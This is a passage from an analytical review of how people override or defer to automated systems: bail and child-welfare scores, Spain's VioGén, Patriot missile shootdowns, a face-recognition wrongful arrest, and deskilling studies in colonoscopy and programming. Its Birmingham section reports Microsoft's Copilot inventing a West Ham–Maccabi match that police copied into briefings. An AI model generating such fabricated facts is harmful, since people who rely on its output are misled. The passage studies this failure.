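The better and weaker judges seem to differ mainly in how they used information that the algorithm ignored. Each judge received a report with details such as whether the defendant was homeless or showed signs of mental illness. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker ones gave more importance to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also put too much weight on an out-of-state address. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for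 a serious violent offence, they detained more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases, but the people they released did not behave detectably better.

All of these judges had information that the system lacked, but most used it badly, so extra information alone is not enough to make an override useful. The judges also had little opportunity to test what they knew. They generally decided before the hearing, based on the report. Hearings usually lasted less than five minutes, and the judges rarely asked the defendant anything.

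One objection is that the judges may have had other aims, even though the law in this city allows them to consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again. But the results were similar when the researchers counted only new arrests for violence, and when they weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society. A judge's performance in the first half of the period also predicted performance in the second half fairly well, so luck doesn't explain the differences between judges. Still, the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise for a court to identify the best tenth and let only them override the algorithm.

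The two studies are compatible. The Allegheny research examined whether workers followed scores based on bad data, and it doesn't establish that they were right to override correct ones. An older study of Maryland courts, which De-Arteaga and colleagues cite, also relied on accidental errors, in this case arithmetic mistakes people had made when calculating recommended sentences. Judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly short for violent offences, but to discount those that were mistakenly long. Operators may therefore correct errors in one direction but miss them in the other.

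### Disagreements that leave no record

Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, found that operators who disagree with a recommendation do several things besides overriding it, though studies of override records assume that they always override. She interviewed 74 people who work on pretrial release in the United States, 48 of them in Virginia, and visited eight jurisdictions. In Virginia, pretrial officers interview defendants in jail, fill in a risk assessment and send a recommendation to the judge. They may override the tool's recommendation with a written justification, but state guidelines limit overrides to 15% of cases.

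Some officers get around the limit on overrides by describing aggravating or mitigating circumstances in their report without recording a formal override. Others change the tool's inputs. One officer told Riley that when a defendant was close to a cutoff, he would alter the answers on employment and drug history to see whether the recommendation changed, and sometimes kept the new result. The answers leave much to the officer's judgment. Two officers in the same agency disagreed about whether a defendant needed to work 20 or 30 hours a week to count as employed.

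All of these cases look like agreement in a database, so the override rate underestimates how often staff disagree with the tool. For example, when an officer changes the answers until the tool gives the desired result, the final recommendation matches the officer's view. A limit on overrides makes the rate even less informative, because staff at an agency that reports 14% might have overridden 30% without the limit.

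Officers overrode the tool for different reasons. One thought that a homeless daily heroin user would be safer in jail. Another recommended against release in rape cases so that the judge would take responsibility for any release: "I am overriding a computer, let the judge override me." One agency added a disclaimer to its reports that the recommendations were automatic and did not reflect anyone's professional opinion. Other officers believed that nobody should override the tool. The interviews can't establish how common each practice is, but they show that an officer recorded as agreeing with the tool may actually disagree with it.

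A recorded agreement may also have little to do with the score. Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges in four large US courts for *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* and found that they cited scores when it suited them and otherwise set them aside. One judge said he sometimes used a favourable score to justify releasing a defendant whom the victim wanted in jail. Another found the score most useful when he had no time to read the file. Both judges' decisions would be recorded as agreement, though only the second judge's clearly show deference.

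Esthappan also watched a judge interrupt a public defender who was citing a low score to argue for release. The defendant had carried a gun with a high-capacity magazine, which the score did not take into account, and the judge detained him. Like the better judges in the bail study, she had information that the tool lacked, but nobody can check whether she was right, because he was not released. In interviews, judges said they feared public anger over releases that went wrong but faced no similar scrutiny over unnecessary detentions.

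### Systems that staff almost never override

Spanish police have used a system called VioGén since 2007 to assess women who report violence by a partner or former partner. An officer fills in a questionnaire, and a formula assigns one of several risk levels. According to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), women with low scores mostly receive follow-up calls, while those at extreme risk may get 24-hour police surveillance. Officers can change the result, but Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) reports that they keep it 95% of the time.

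Eticas, which audits algorithms, took that figure from a 2014 study. AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020) also relies on a study from that year, and *AI that suggests solutions* (Sanz Gallardo, 2026) repeats the figure and credits Eticas. The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) attributes a figure of about 95% to the New York Times, which may have made a new count or relied on the old one. The 2014 study cannot show how officers have behaved since Spain's 2025 reform of the system, which abolished the "no risk" category and required officers to gather more information about each woman's circumstances.

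Eticas also restates the figure as 95% of officers leaving the score alone, which is different from 95% of scores being left alone. If every officer changed the score in five of every 100 cases, 95% of scores would stand even though no officer accepted them all. AlgorithmWatch describes officers' power to raise the score. If they only ever raise it, we can't tell from the remaining 5% whether they notice scores that are too high.

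Officers would often agree with the system even without seeing its result. In November 2024, VioGén classified about 85% of the women in its active cases as facing little risk. If an officer and the formula each independently put 85% of women in a lower-risk group, they would agree in about 75% of cases (0.85² + 0.15²). An officer who considered the same facts as the formula would agree with it more often. A rate of 95% is still high, but it should be compared with how often officers would agree without seeing the result, which nobody knows.

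There is still reason to suspect that officers defer to VioGén's scores. Eticas cites research suggesting that officers question the score less when they have more work. Sanz Gallardo argues that the first classification becomes an anchor, partly because each risk level comes with a set of police measures. Lobna Hemid's husband killed her in 2022 after VioGén classified her as low risk. A record that an officer accepted such a score would not show whether the officer agreed with it, had doubts or never thought about it.

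Spanish law requires audits of fully automated decisions by public bodies, but the rule doesn't cover VioGén because a police officer makes the final decision. Eticas argues that independent audits should be compulsory anyway, because officers rarely change the system's assessment.

Polish job centres overrode their profiling system even less often. From 2014, the system sorted unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could receive. The Panoptykon Foundation, a digital-rights group in Warsaw, reported that staff changed the profile in fewer than one in 100 cases. Staff entered the answers that produced the profile, so, like the officers in Virginia, they could have influenced the result without recording an override. Poland abandoned the system in 2019 after its constitutional court ruled against it.

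In the United Kingdom, the Home Office uses a tool that recommends which immigration cases staff should act on. The campaign group Privacy International reported in 2024, from documents it had obtained, that officials had to explain in writing why they rejected a recommendation but not why they accepted one. This rule made rejecting a recommendation more work than accepting it, but it doesn't show how often officials deferred. The Home Office says that a person reviews every recommendation.

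### What an override rate can show

A low override rate is what we would expect from a good tool with attentive staff. It is also what we would expect from a bad tool whose output nobody reads. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *d* the share of wrong outputs that staff override, and *f* the share of right outputs that they override. Then

override rate = *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

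The records give only the figure on the left, and very different offices can produce the same one.

| | Good tool, careful staff | Bad tool, unread output |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs per 1,000 | 50 | 300 |
| Wrong outputs overridden | 45 (90%) | 15 (5%) |
| Right outputs overridden | 5 (0.5%) | 35 (5%) |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Errors in final decisions | 10 | 320 |

In the second office, staff override one case in 20 for reasons unrelated to whether the output is right. A higher override rate would not show that staff can recognize wrong outputs, since most of the bail judges got worse results by overriding.

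An override rate is more useful when someone has measured the tool's errors separately. If an independent check finds that 12% of outputs are wrong and staff override 5%, then at least 7% of all outputs were wrong and went uncorrected, even if every override was justified. For risk scores, the check has to compare groups of people with similar scores or look for mistakes in the data, because one person's outcome can't show that a predicted probability was wrong.

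Kent, Fazel and colleagues (2026), in *Risk assessment tools in policing contexts*, recommend that police forces monitor how often staff override a tool and whether they raise or lower the risk level. They cite a study in which professionals' overrides made a tool's predictions less accurate overall, although overrides that raised the risk level did better than those that lowered it. They would allow overrides only for circumstances that the tool does not capture, and only with a written justification. This would discourage staff from counting the same fact twice, but if staff can accept an output without justification, it would also create the imbalance that Privacy International criticised in the British system.

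Records can show more directly whether a recommendation influences decisions. In the bail study, release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the algorithm's advice switches from release to detention. Defendants on either side of that score probably don't differ enough in risk to explain the drop. Before Allegheny County introduced its tool, workers investigated 58% of the calls that would have received a mandatory flag. Afterwards, they investigated 71% of such calls. Neither comparison shows whether decisions improved. But if an agency's decisions didn't change at all when it introduced a tool, a low override rate would probably mean that staff already agreed with the tool rather than deferred to it.

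## Investigations of failures that operators did not stop

Override records show that an officer or judge accepted a score, but seldom why. After a serious failure, investigators can interview the people involved, read their emails and work out what each person knew. The three cases below include a missile crew that had less than a minute to question a computer's output and a police force that had six weeks.

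### Patriot missiles and friendly aircraft

The US Army's Patriot system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and guides interceptors towards threats. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American fighter, killing three people. Fox News reported a third incident in which a Patriot mistakenly tracked another American fighter and the fighter bombed a radar in response.

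According to the UK Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado, the battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their radar indicated that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them. Such missiles home in on radar signals. The crew sent an electronic "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. They fired, and both airmen died. The inquiry found that the crew had followed their rules of engagement for self-defence.

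The symbol and the missing reply were both poor evidence. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the Tornado's IFF equipment had probably lost power, although its crew thought it was working. The computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered models from all over the world, and the Tornado matched it when the aircraft began its descent towards its own airbase. The inquiry thought the definition should have been narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq, according to *Gulf Tornado BOI Published (Merged)*, a forum thread that quotes the official summary.

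Suppose 10,000 friendly flights pass a battery, IFF fails on one in 1,000, and a fifth of the aircraft with failed IFF descend in a way that matches the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The computer will then classify two friendly aircraft as missiles. If the enemy fires one real anti-radiation missile in the same period, two of the three warnings are false, even though the computer applied its criteria correctly each time. To judge a warning, the crew needed to know roughly how many anti-radiation missiles Iraq had and how often IFF failed.

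The Patriot crew had one clue that the track might be friendly. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Panavia Tornado GR Mk 4A ZG710, Sunday 23 March 2003* places the Patriot inside the base where the Tornado was about to land, so a returning aircraft would descend towards the battery. But FlightGlobal reports that the crew were newly trained, were monitoring up to 50 tracks and had less than a minute to decide. Because of its communications equipment, the battery was also operating "autonomously", meaning that it was working alone, not that the computer fired by itself.

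Some operators knew that Patriots made mistakes. *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004) quotes Robert Riggs, a reporter embedded with a battery, who said that the battery's screens showed missiles that did not exist and labelled friendly aircraft as ballistic missiles. But knowing that some warnings are false doesn't help a crew tell which ones. If the Tornado had been a missile, holding fire could have killed the people in the battery.

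The Defense Science Board, a panel of Pentagon advisers, later concluded that Patriots had too much autonomy and that troops should have played a greater role in choosing targets, according to SpaceNews. But people did decide to fire at the Tornado, so a greater role would have helped them only if they had also had better information. The Board made a related criticism, that the military could not combine data from the Patriot's radar with data from other sensors. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* reports that the Board also found the underlying problem "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it.

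### Two ways to train a missile crew

Kahn and colleagues blame the shootdowns partly on the Army's training and doctrine, which they compare with the US Navy's. Navy ships use a similar system called AEGIS. Both systems can be set to leave identification to people, to identify targets but wait for someone to order an attack, or to fire unless someone stops them.

The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic firing the Patriot's default mode, and critics said the Army's training relied on rote drills. The Navy had several qualified sailors help identify each radar track, even when AEGIS could do so automatically. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment might be faulty and told sailors to get as many aircraft as possible to look at an unidentified contact.

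Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Army's approach taught crews to react quickly and trust the system. In some of the 2003 incidents, the Patriot was in a mode that required a person to approve the attack, and the person approved the wrong target. Requiring human approval does little to prevent such errors if crews have learned to approve automatically.

The comparison is weaker evidence that the Navy's approach is safer. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, which used AEGIS, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, AEGIS had correctly identified the plane as civilian and climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported that it was military and descending. More deference to the system would have saved the passengers.

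The Navy's manual also told sailors to assume that a contact was an enemy if it did not answer the IFF query and time was short. A Navy crew with the same information as the Patriot battery might therefore have fired at the Tornado too. The crew's training would have helped mainly if there had been time to ask someone else to look. The two services also faced different threats. One disaster under the Navy's approach and three incidents under the Army's are too few to compare their error rates.

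### An arrest after a face-recognition match

Police investigating a past crime usually have much more time. On 14 July 2025, officers arrested Angela Lipps at her home in Tennessee over a bank fraud in North Dakota. Vagle (2026) recounts in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* that a face-recognition program had picked her out from billions of photographs collected from the internet. She had proof that she was in Tennessee at the time of the fraud, and she had never been to North Dakota. She spent 163 days in jail before a judge dismissed the charges on 24 December.

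Vagle relies on news reports from March 2026, which provide less evidence than an official inquiry would. He says it is unclear how much the police did to confirm the match before they obtained a warrant. The West Fargo police admitted to "a few errors", including their reliance on AI tools used by a "partner agency". They did not know how the software had reached its result. The software's manufacturer said that trained officers must always find independent evidence to support a match.

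Face searches need this evidence because even very accurate software will find lookalikes in a large enough database. If the software wrongly matches a stranger to the culprit's picture once in 10 million comparisons, a search of a billion people's photographs will match about 100 strangers. Every match is wrong if the culprit is not in the database.

An officer who agrees that the two faces look alike adds little evidence, because the software selected the photograph for its resemblance to the culprit. Treating the officer's agreement as separate evidence is the same double counting that Agarwal and colleagues found among radiologists. Phone records or a witness placing Lipps in Tennessee would have been evidence independent of the match.

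Several people could have stopped the case, including the police, the prosecutors who brought the charges and whoever approved the warrant. The fraud was over, so nobody had to decide within minutes. But another agency ran the search, and it is unclear what it passed on. An officer who receives only a name can't see how good the picture was or how many other people matched it, but can still ask where the suspect was on the day of the crime.

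Vagle also cites reports of mistaken arrests after face-recognition matches in New York and Orlando, and a *Washington Post* investigation into police who ignored standards for using such matches. Lipps's case therefore isn't unique, but these reports don't show how common such arrests are.

### A football match that never took place

In Birmingham, England, a false statement from an AI assistant passed through several layers of police command without anyone stopping it. Aston Villa were due to play the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv on 6 November 2025. On the advice of West Midlands Police, the city's Safety Advisory Group decided to exclude Maccabi's supporters. The police later gave the group a written report stating that Maccabi's most recent match in the UK had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023. That match never took place, and the claim had been generated by Microsoft's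 AI assistant, Copilot.

In a letter to Parliament, the force's chief constable, Craig Guildford, traces the error through the force (Guildford, 2026). The remaining details come from two official investigations, reported in the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) and in a letter from the chief inspector of constabulary, *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026).

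| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 September | An intelligence manager uses Copilot to find out when Maccabi last played in the UK, and emails the result to the "silver" commander, who puts it in the operational plan |
| 17 September | The manager repeats it at the first meeting of the "gold" group, which sets strategy |
| 10 October | The gold commander writes to the advisory group's chair, with inaccurate claims about violence at a Maccabi match in Amsterdam, some of them from an AI search |
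| 16 October | The advisory group decides to exclude Maccabi's supporters |
| 23 October | The police finish a written report that includes the invented match |
| 24 October | The advisory group meets to consider the risks afresh |

The police did not mention the West Ham match in their briefing on 16 October, so it could not have directly persuaded the advisory group to impose the ban. But Cooke points out that the commanders would have had the inaccurate information in mind when they recommended the ban. The chair had also received some AI-generated claims before the decision, in the letter of 10 October.

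Cooke found eight inaccuracies in the written report. For example, it said that Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into a river in Amsterdam. Dutch police said that apparently pro-Palestinian people had thrown one Maccabi fan into a canal. The report also said that the Dutch had deployed 5,000 officers, but Dutch commanders said the number was 1,200.

Copilot did not produce all of these errors. Guildford described the figure of 5,000 as a "professional assumption", but the Home Affairs Committee saw confidential evidence that some of the main claims about Amsterdam came from a Copilot query. Both investigations concluded that confirmation bias had influenced the police, who readily accepted claims that made Maccabi's fans look dangerous. The police might have accepted a false rumour from a colleague just as easily, so the case is only weak evidence of a special tendency to trust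 AI.

The police had obtained official Dutch reports that contradicted several of the claims, and 41 days passed between the Copilot search and the ban. Karen Bradley, the committee's chair, told MPs that a call to London's Metropolitan Police would quickly have shown that the West Ham match never happened (Hansard, *Thursday 26th February 2026*, 2026).

### How a missing source discourages a check

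People who read about the match in the operational plan had no obvious reason to make that call. The plan gave an opponent, a competition and an exact date, as a fixture list would. A reader who knew that the information came from Copilot could have looked for the match in the sources Copilot cited, or noticed that there were none, but a reader who thought that an intelligence officer had found it in police records would have had less reason to doubt it.

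Repetition may have made the claim more convincing. It appeared in an email, a plan, a briefing and a report, all of which came from the same search. Two independent sources that are each wrong 5% of the time will both be wrong in only 1 of 400 cases, but four copies of one such source will all be wrong in 1 of 20.

Even the chief constable did not know where the claim had come from. He told MPs on 1 December that it came from "social media scraping", and on 6 January that it came from a Google search and that his force did not use AI. According to his letter, he learned on 9 January that Copilot had been used. The committee found that its use was unauthorised and that staff had not initially told him. But staff had told others in the force by 6 January, and the committee criticised him for not investigating properly after MPs first asked.

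The force's normal checks might have caught the error, but nobody had properly validated all of the written report's contents. Cooke found that some of the material had never passed through the force's intelligence unit, and that the officer in charge of intelligence for the operation had not helped to prepare the report.

The advisory group could ask questions and reject the advice, but it was in a weaker position because it relied on the police for answers. Its chair asked the police for a clearer rationale on 9 October and received the inaccurate letter the next day. Before the meeting on 24 October, the chair asked for robust information and received the report with the invented match. The committee said the group should still have questioned claims about Amsterdam that anyone could check against public records.

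Investigators have not yet determined who was at fault. In August 2026, the police watchdog said it was investigating five people, including Guildford. IOPC (2026) includes an allegation that a staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. If this is true, it would matter whether that person knew the information was wrong or never checked it.

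### Unwillingness, ignorance and lack of time

The three cases involve different mixtures of unwillingness and inability to challenge the system.

| Who could have objected | Willingness | Knowledge | Time and authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot crew | Training encouraged trust | Could not tell that the aircraft's IFF had failed | Could hold fire, but had under a minute |
| Police in the Lipps case | Apparently did not look for evidence that would clear her | Relied on another agency's search | Ample |
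| West Midlands commanders | Accepted claims that fitted their view | Some did not know that Copilot was the source | Ample |
| Birmingham's advisory group | Asked for more evidence, then relied on it | Depended on the police | Could reject the advice, but had little means of investigating it |

The Patriot crew needed a narrower definition of a missile, or a link to someone who knew where friendly aircraft were. Advice to be more sceptical would probably have done little for them. In the Lipps case, a rule requiring evidence independent of the match before any arrest would have helped, if prosecutors and judges had enforced it. West Midlands Police needed to label AI-generated claims and keep the label when copying them into other documents.

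A label would not have been enough if nobody wanted to check, and commanders who already believed that Maccabi's fans were unusually dangerous might have ignored it. Managers can also defend a system despite strong evidence that it is wrong, as they did in Britain's Post Office Horizon scandal.

### What investigations cannot count

Investigators study failures, so their reports can't show how often deference causes harm. Nobody opens an inquiry when a missile crew realises that a target is friendly and holds fire, or when a detective discards a bad face match. An inquiry can show that required human approval failed to stop an error, but not how many others it stopped.

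The Patriot case is unusual because we know how often the batteries fired. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory puts friendly fire at 18% of engagements. This matches the figures from Fox News, which reported that Patriots apparently shot down nine Iraqi missiles and two friendly aircraft. *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* gives three out of 12, probably because it includes an incident in which an American aircraft bombed a radar. With only 11 engagements, chance could account for much of the 18%, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 52%.

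Even a precise figure would not show how often crews accepted wrong outputs, because it leaves out the false warnings they ignored. Two mistaken shootdowns would mean that crews failed to stop half of the errors if Patriots mislabelled four friendly aircraft as threats, but only 5% if Patriots mislabelled 40.

Many failures also go unnoticed. Lipps could prove that she was in another state, but someone at home alone near the crime scene might be convicted, and the case would look like a success for face recognition. In Birmingham, the invented match was discovered because the ban caused a national controversy. Cooke's team examined about 200 documents and interviewed 20 people, which no police force does for a routine briefing.

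Investigators also know the outcome, which can make the warning signs look more obvious than they were. A descending track near an airbase is easy to recognise as a returning Tornado when you already know that it was one. Interviewees may have reasons to protect themselves. In Birmingham, the British and Dutch police disagreed about what they had told each other in an online meeting, and the British officer who attended had thrown away his handwritten notes.

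To estimate how often police wrongly defer to face recognition, researchers would need a record of every search, including which matches detectives rejected and on what evidence. They would also need to recheck a random sample of arrests that nobody had questioned.

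## Whether the skill to challenge fades with use

Operators who work with a system for months may become worse at doing the task alone and therefore miss more of the system's errors. Several studies have tested whether unaided performance declines, but very few have tested whether operators then catch fewer errors.

Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin (2025), in *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use*, separate three problems that people often merge. Medical Brief's *AI threat of 'de-skilling' for medical trainees* summarises them roughly as follows:

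- *Deskilling*: someone loses a skill they once had because they rely on the system.
- *Never-skilling*: a learner never acquires the skill.
- *Mis-skilling*: a learner picks up the system's errors.

A hospital can detect deskilling by comparing doctors' unaided results with their earlier ones, which is why *AI as Teammate* (2026) calls it the most visible of these problems. Someone who never acquired the skill has no earlier results, so researchers need a comparison group that learned without AI. Mis-skilling may barely change a person's average accuracy, because it mainly affects cases the system gets wrong.

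### Two colonoscopy studies

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for polyps, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI systems mark suspected polyps on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The 19 doctors averaged nearly 28 years' experience. Without AI, they found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before its introduction and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after.

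Differences between the patients in the two periods may explain some of the fall in detection. Those in the second period were slightly younger, which should lower detection, and more of them were men, which should raise it. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. But Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity for people on their waiting lists, carrying out almost twice as many diagnostic colonoscopies as before. The new patients may have differed in ways the records don't show, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The study has no data on how long the inspections took.

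On days when the AI was on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies. This was also below the earlier unaided rate, though the difference could be due to chance. A change in the patients could have lowered both this rate and the later unaided rate, as could a loss of skill that the AI only partly made up for. Budzyń and colleagues' interpretation is closer to the second explanation.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists other objections, including that two secondary measures showed no statistically significant fall. One of these, the average number of adenomas per colonoscopy, dropped about 20%, from 0.54 to 0.43. The main measure fell by much the same proportion, so this result hardly counts against the finding. The number of advanced adenomas, which carry a higher risk of cancer, stayed the same, but the margin of error was wide enough to include a fall of almost half.

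The speed of the decline is harder to explain. Budzyń and colleagues argue that experienced doctors' skills were unlikely to change much in a few months for reasons other than AI use. But such a short period also makes it less likely that the doctors forgot how to recognise a polyp. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to AI become less motivated and focused without it. If so, the doctors may still have had the ability but used it less.

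*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori co-wrote both studies.

| | Budzyń and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced |
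| Later unaided test | On AI-free days, while still using AI on others | After AI was removed |
| What counted | At least one adenoma or cancer of any size | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more, as judged by the doctor |
| Experienced doctors without AI | 28.4% before, 22.4% after | 28.3% before, 27.2% after |
| Inexperienced doctors without AI | Not studied | 31.9% before, 36.3% after |

Neither change in the Norwegian study was statistically significant. Three of the experienced doctors found polyps more often after using AI than before, and three found them less often.

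### Why the results might differ

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline disappears once people stop using AI, which would fit a lapse of attention better than a lasting loss of skill. They also say that exposure to AI had a stronger effect in Poland because the doctors there were still using it. However, the Norwegian doctors had used AI more, averaging about 134 colonoscopies with it each, compared with about 39 in the Polish data. The Polish figure leaves out screening procedures and the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after AI arrived.

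The outcome measures may also matter. If using AI mainly weakens the search for tiny polyps, a measure that excludes polyps under 5 mm would miss the effect. The number of advanced adenomas found in Poland did not change, which is consistent with this explanation. The studies give no sign that doctors became worse at finding the most dangerous growths, but neither is precise enough to rule that out.

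The experienced Norwegian doctors seem to have relied on the AI very little, so they may have had little reason to lose skill. They found polyps in 26.7% of colonoscopies with it, a slightly lower share than without it, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been averse to using it.

The inexperienced doctors did benefit from AI, finding polyps in 39.5% of colonoscopies while they had it, so we might expect them to lose more once it was gone. Normal improvement could have hidden a loss, because they were still learning and an average of 17 months passed between their first and last phases. Two doctors who improved did more than half of the group's colonoscopies in the last phase, while three others did 25 or fewer each. After Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between doctors, the estimated change was close to zero.

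The Norwegian result is also compatible with a moderate loss, since the 95% confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The interval excludes a decline as large as the Polish estimate, but the Polish result is compatible with a smaller decline.

A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues found that detection without AI held steady after AI was introduced. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a reassuring signal. Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may improve anyway over that long a period, and that this improvement could again hide a loss of skill.

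Even if doctors do get worse at finding polyps without AI, the overall effect might not be harmful. In a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may reasonably shift their effort from spotting polyps to exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding which growths matter. They think this shift becomes unsafe if hospitals don't preserve the skills doctors need when the AI fails or misleads them. In reply, Budzyń and colleagues called their own study hypothesis-generating. A temporary drop in attention on AI-free days is plausible, but the evidence so far for a lasting loss of skill in experienced doctors is weak.

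### People who learn with AI

Learners have less skill to lose, but they may miss the practice that would have built it. However, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found better results among new endoscopists who had trained with AI. It compared three of them with three who had trained without it. In their first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies each, the AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%. The AI-trained doctors also seem to have inspected the bowel for about a minute longer, perhaps because frequent alerts had taught them to look carefully, though 38% of the timings were missing.

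The 6,000 patients make the comparison look more precise than it is, because the difference in training applied to only six doctors. They were not randomly assigned to their training. Individual doctors also vary widely (in Norway, the experienced doctors' initial detection rates ranged from 12% to 37%), so three slightly more careful trainees could have produced the same result.

Randomised experiments with programmers and students give stronger evidence that AI can hinder learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with an unfamiliar software library. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the largest gap on debugging questions. These questions test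 whether someone can tell that code is wrong and why, which is close to the ability to challenge an AI's output. The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster.

Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin identified three patterns in which people stayed mentally engaged, for instance by asking for explanations, and average scores for these ranged from 65% to 86%. Averages for the other three patterns ranged from 24% to 39%. But participants chose how to use the AI, so the more capable or curious ones may have asked better questions. The quiz also came straight after a single session, so the results concern failure to acquire a skill rather than loss of an existing one.

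Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect with fractions in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. In their first experiment, people who had just used an AI solved 57% of the final problems without it, compared with 74% for people who had never had it. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved too few of the earlier problems, and weak participants who had the AI could avoid exclusion by copying its answers. In a second experiment, which used an unaided test beforehand, the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. People who said they had mostly asked the AI for direct answers did worst, at 65%.

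Ten or fifteen minutes with an AI is unlikely to make adults forget fractions. The group without AI had simply practiced more just before the final problems. People who asked the AI for direct answers also skipped more of those problems, 13% compared with 7% in the group without AI, which suggests they were less willing to try. Nobody lost money by skipping, so people might persist longer at work.

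Longer studies give mixed results. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, describes several:

- High-school students with ordinary ChatGPT got 48% better grades in maths practice but 17% worse grades in exams without it. A version that gave hints avoided the loss.
- After a three-month trial with patent lawyers, senior lawyers who had used AI did better than a control group on a task without it. Junior lawyers did no better on average, but more of them had either good or poor scores.
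- Call-centre workers who had used an AI assistant still handled chats faster during outages than they had before they got it.

Yao's own study followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. Yao inferred AI use, rather than observing it, from signs such as solving more problems at the first attempt. After ChatGPT's release, programmers who showed these signs more strongly improved slightly more slowly, except among those who had qualified for contests that ban AI. Yao thinks the qualifying rounds filter out people who use AI as a substitute for practice rather than to support it.

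### Errors that outlast the system

An operator who learns from a system can also learn its mistakes. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked 243 people to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue samples. The diagnosis depended on whether a sample had more dark cells or more light ones. The AI was right about every type of sample except those with 60% dark cells, which it always got wrong. Participants classified 60 samples, including ten of this type, and then another 25 after the researchers switched the AI off.

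| Group | Errors on 60%-dark samples, first phase | Errors on 60%-dark samples, after the AI was off |
|---|---|---|
| Never had AI | 4% | 6% |
| Had AI, with a warning that AI can be wrong | 32% | 15% |
| Had AI, no warning | 35% | 24% |

People who had used the AI without a warning later made four times as many errors on these samples as people who had never had it. The unwarned users also tended to extend the AI's mistake to new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells. More than 80% of the people who used the AI said they had noticed it making errors, and on average they estimated its error rate fairly accurately. Knowing that the AI was sometimes wrong evidently did not always stop them from adopting its mistakes.

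The experiment is more direct evidence about the ability to challenge a system than a fall in adenoma detection, because it concerns the cases the system gets wrong. If operators learn a system's mistakes, they may repeat them even when giving a second opinion without it. But the errors became less common once the AI was off, and the test took place within the same session of about 13 minutes. The experiment can't show whether the effect would last for weeks, or whether professionals would learn such a mistake about a disease they knew well. Ordinary feedback might correct such mistakes, although the physicians who believed an AI's meaningless labels had seen their patients' outcomes.

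Vicente and Matute also cite a case study by Kwong and colleagues, in which clinicians' decisions changed after repeated exposure to a model's predictions, apparently because they had picked up the model's criteria without anyone intending it. Such learning is useful when the criteria are good, and something similar may explain why the call-centre workers stayed faster during outages. The same process can improve an operator's judgement in most cases while making the system's remaining errors harder to catch.

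### From weaker skill to weaker challenge

Whether a loss of unaided skill makes someone worse at challenging a system depends partly on the type of error. To catch an omission error, a doctor has to find a polyp that the AI did not mark, which takes much the same skill as working alone. To catch a commission error, the doctor only has to look at a marked spot and recognise normal tissue. A doctor could therefore become worse at searching but remain good at judging what the AI marks.

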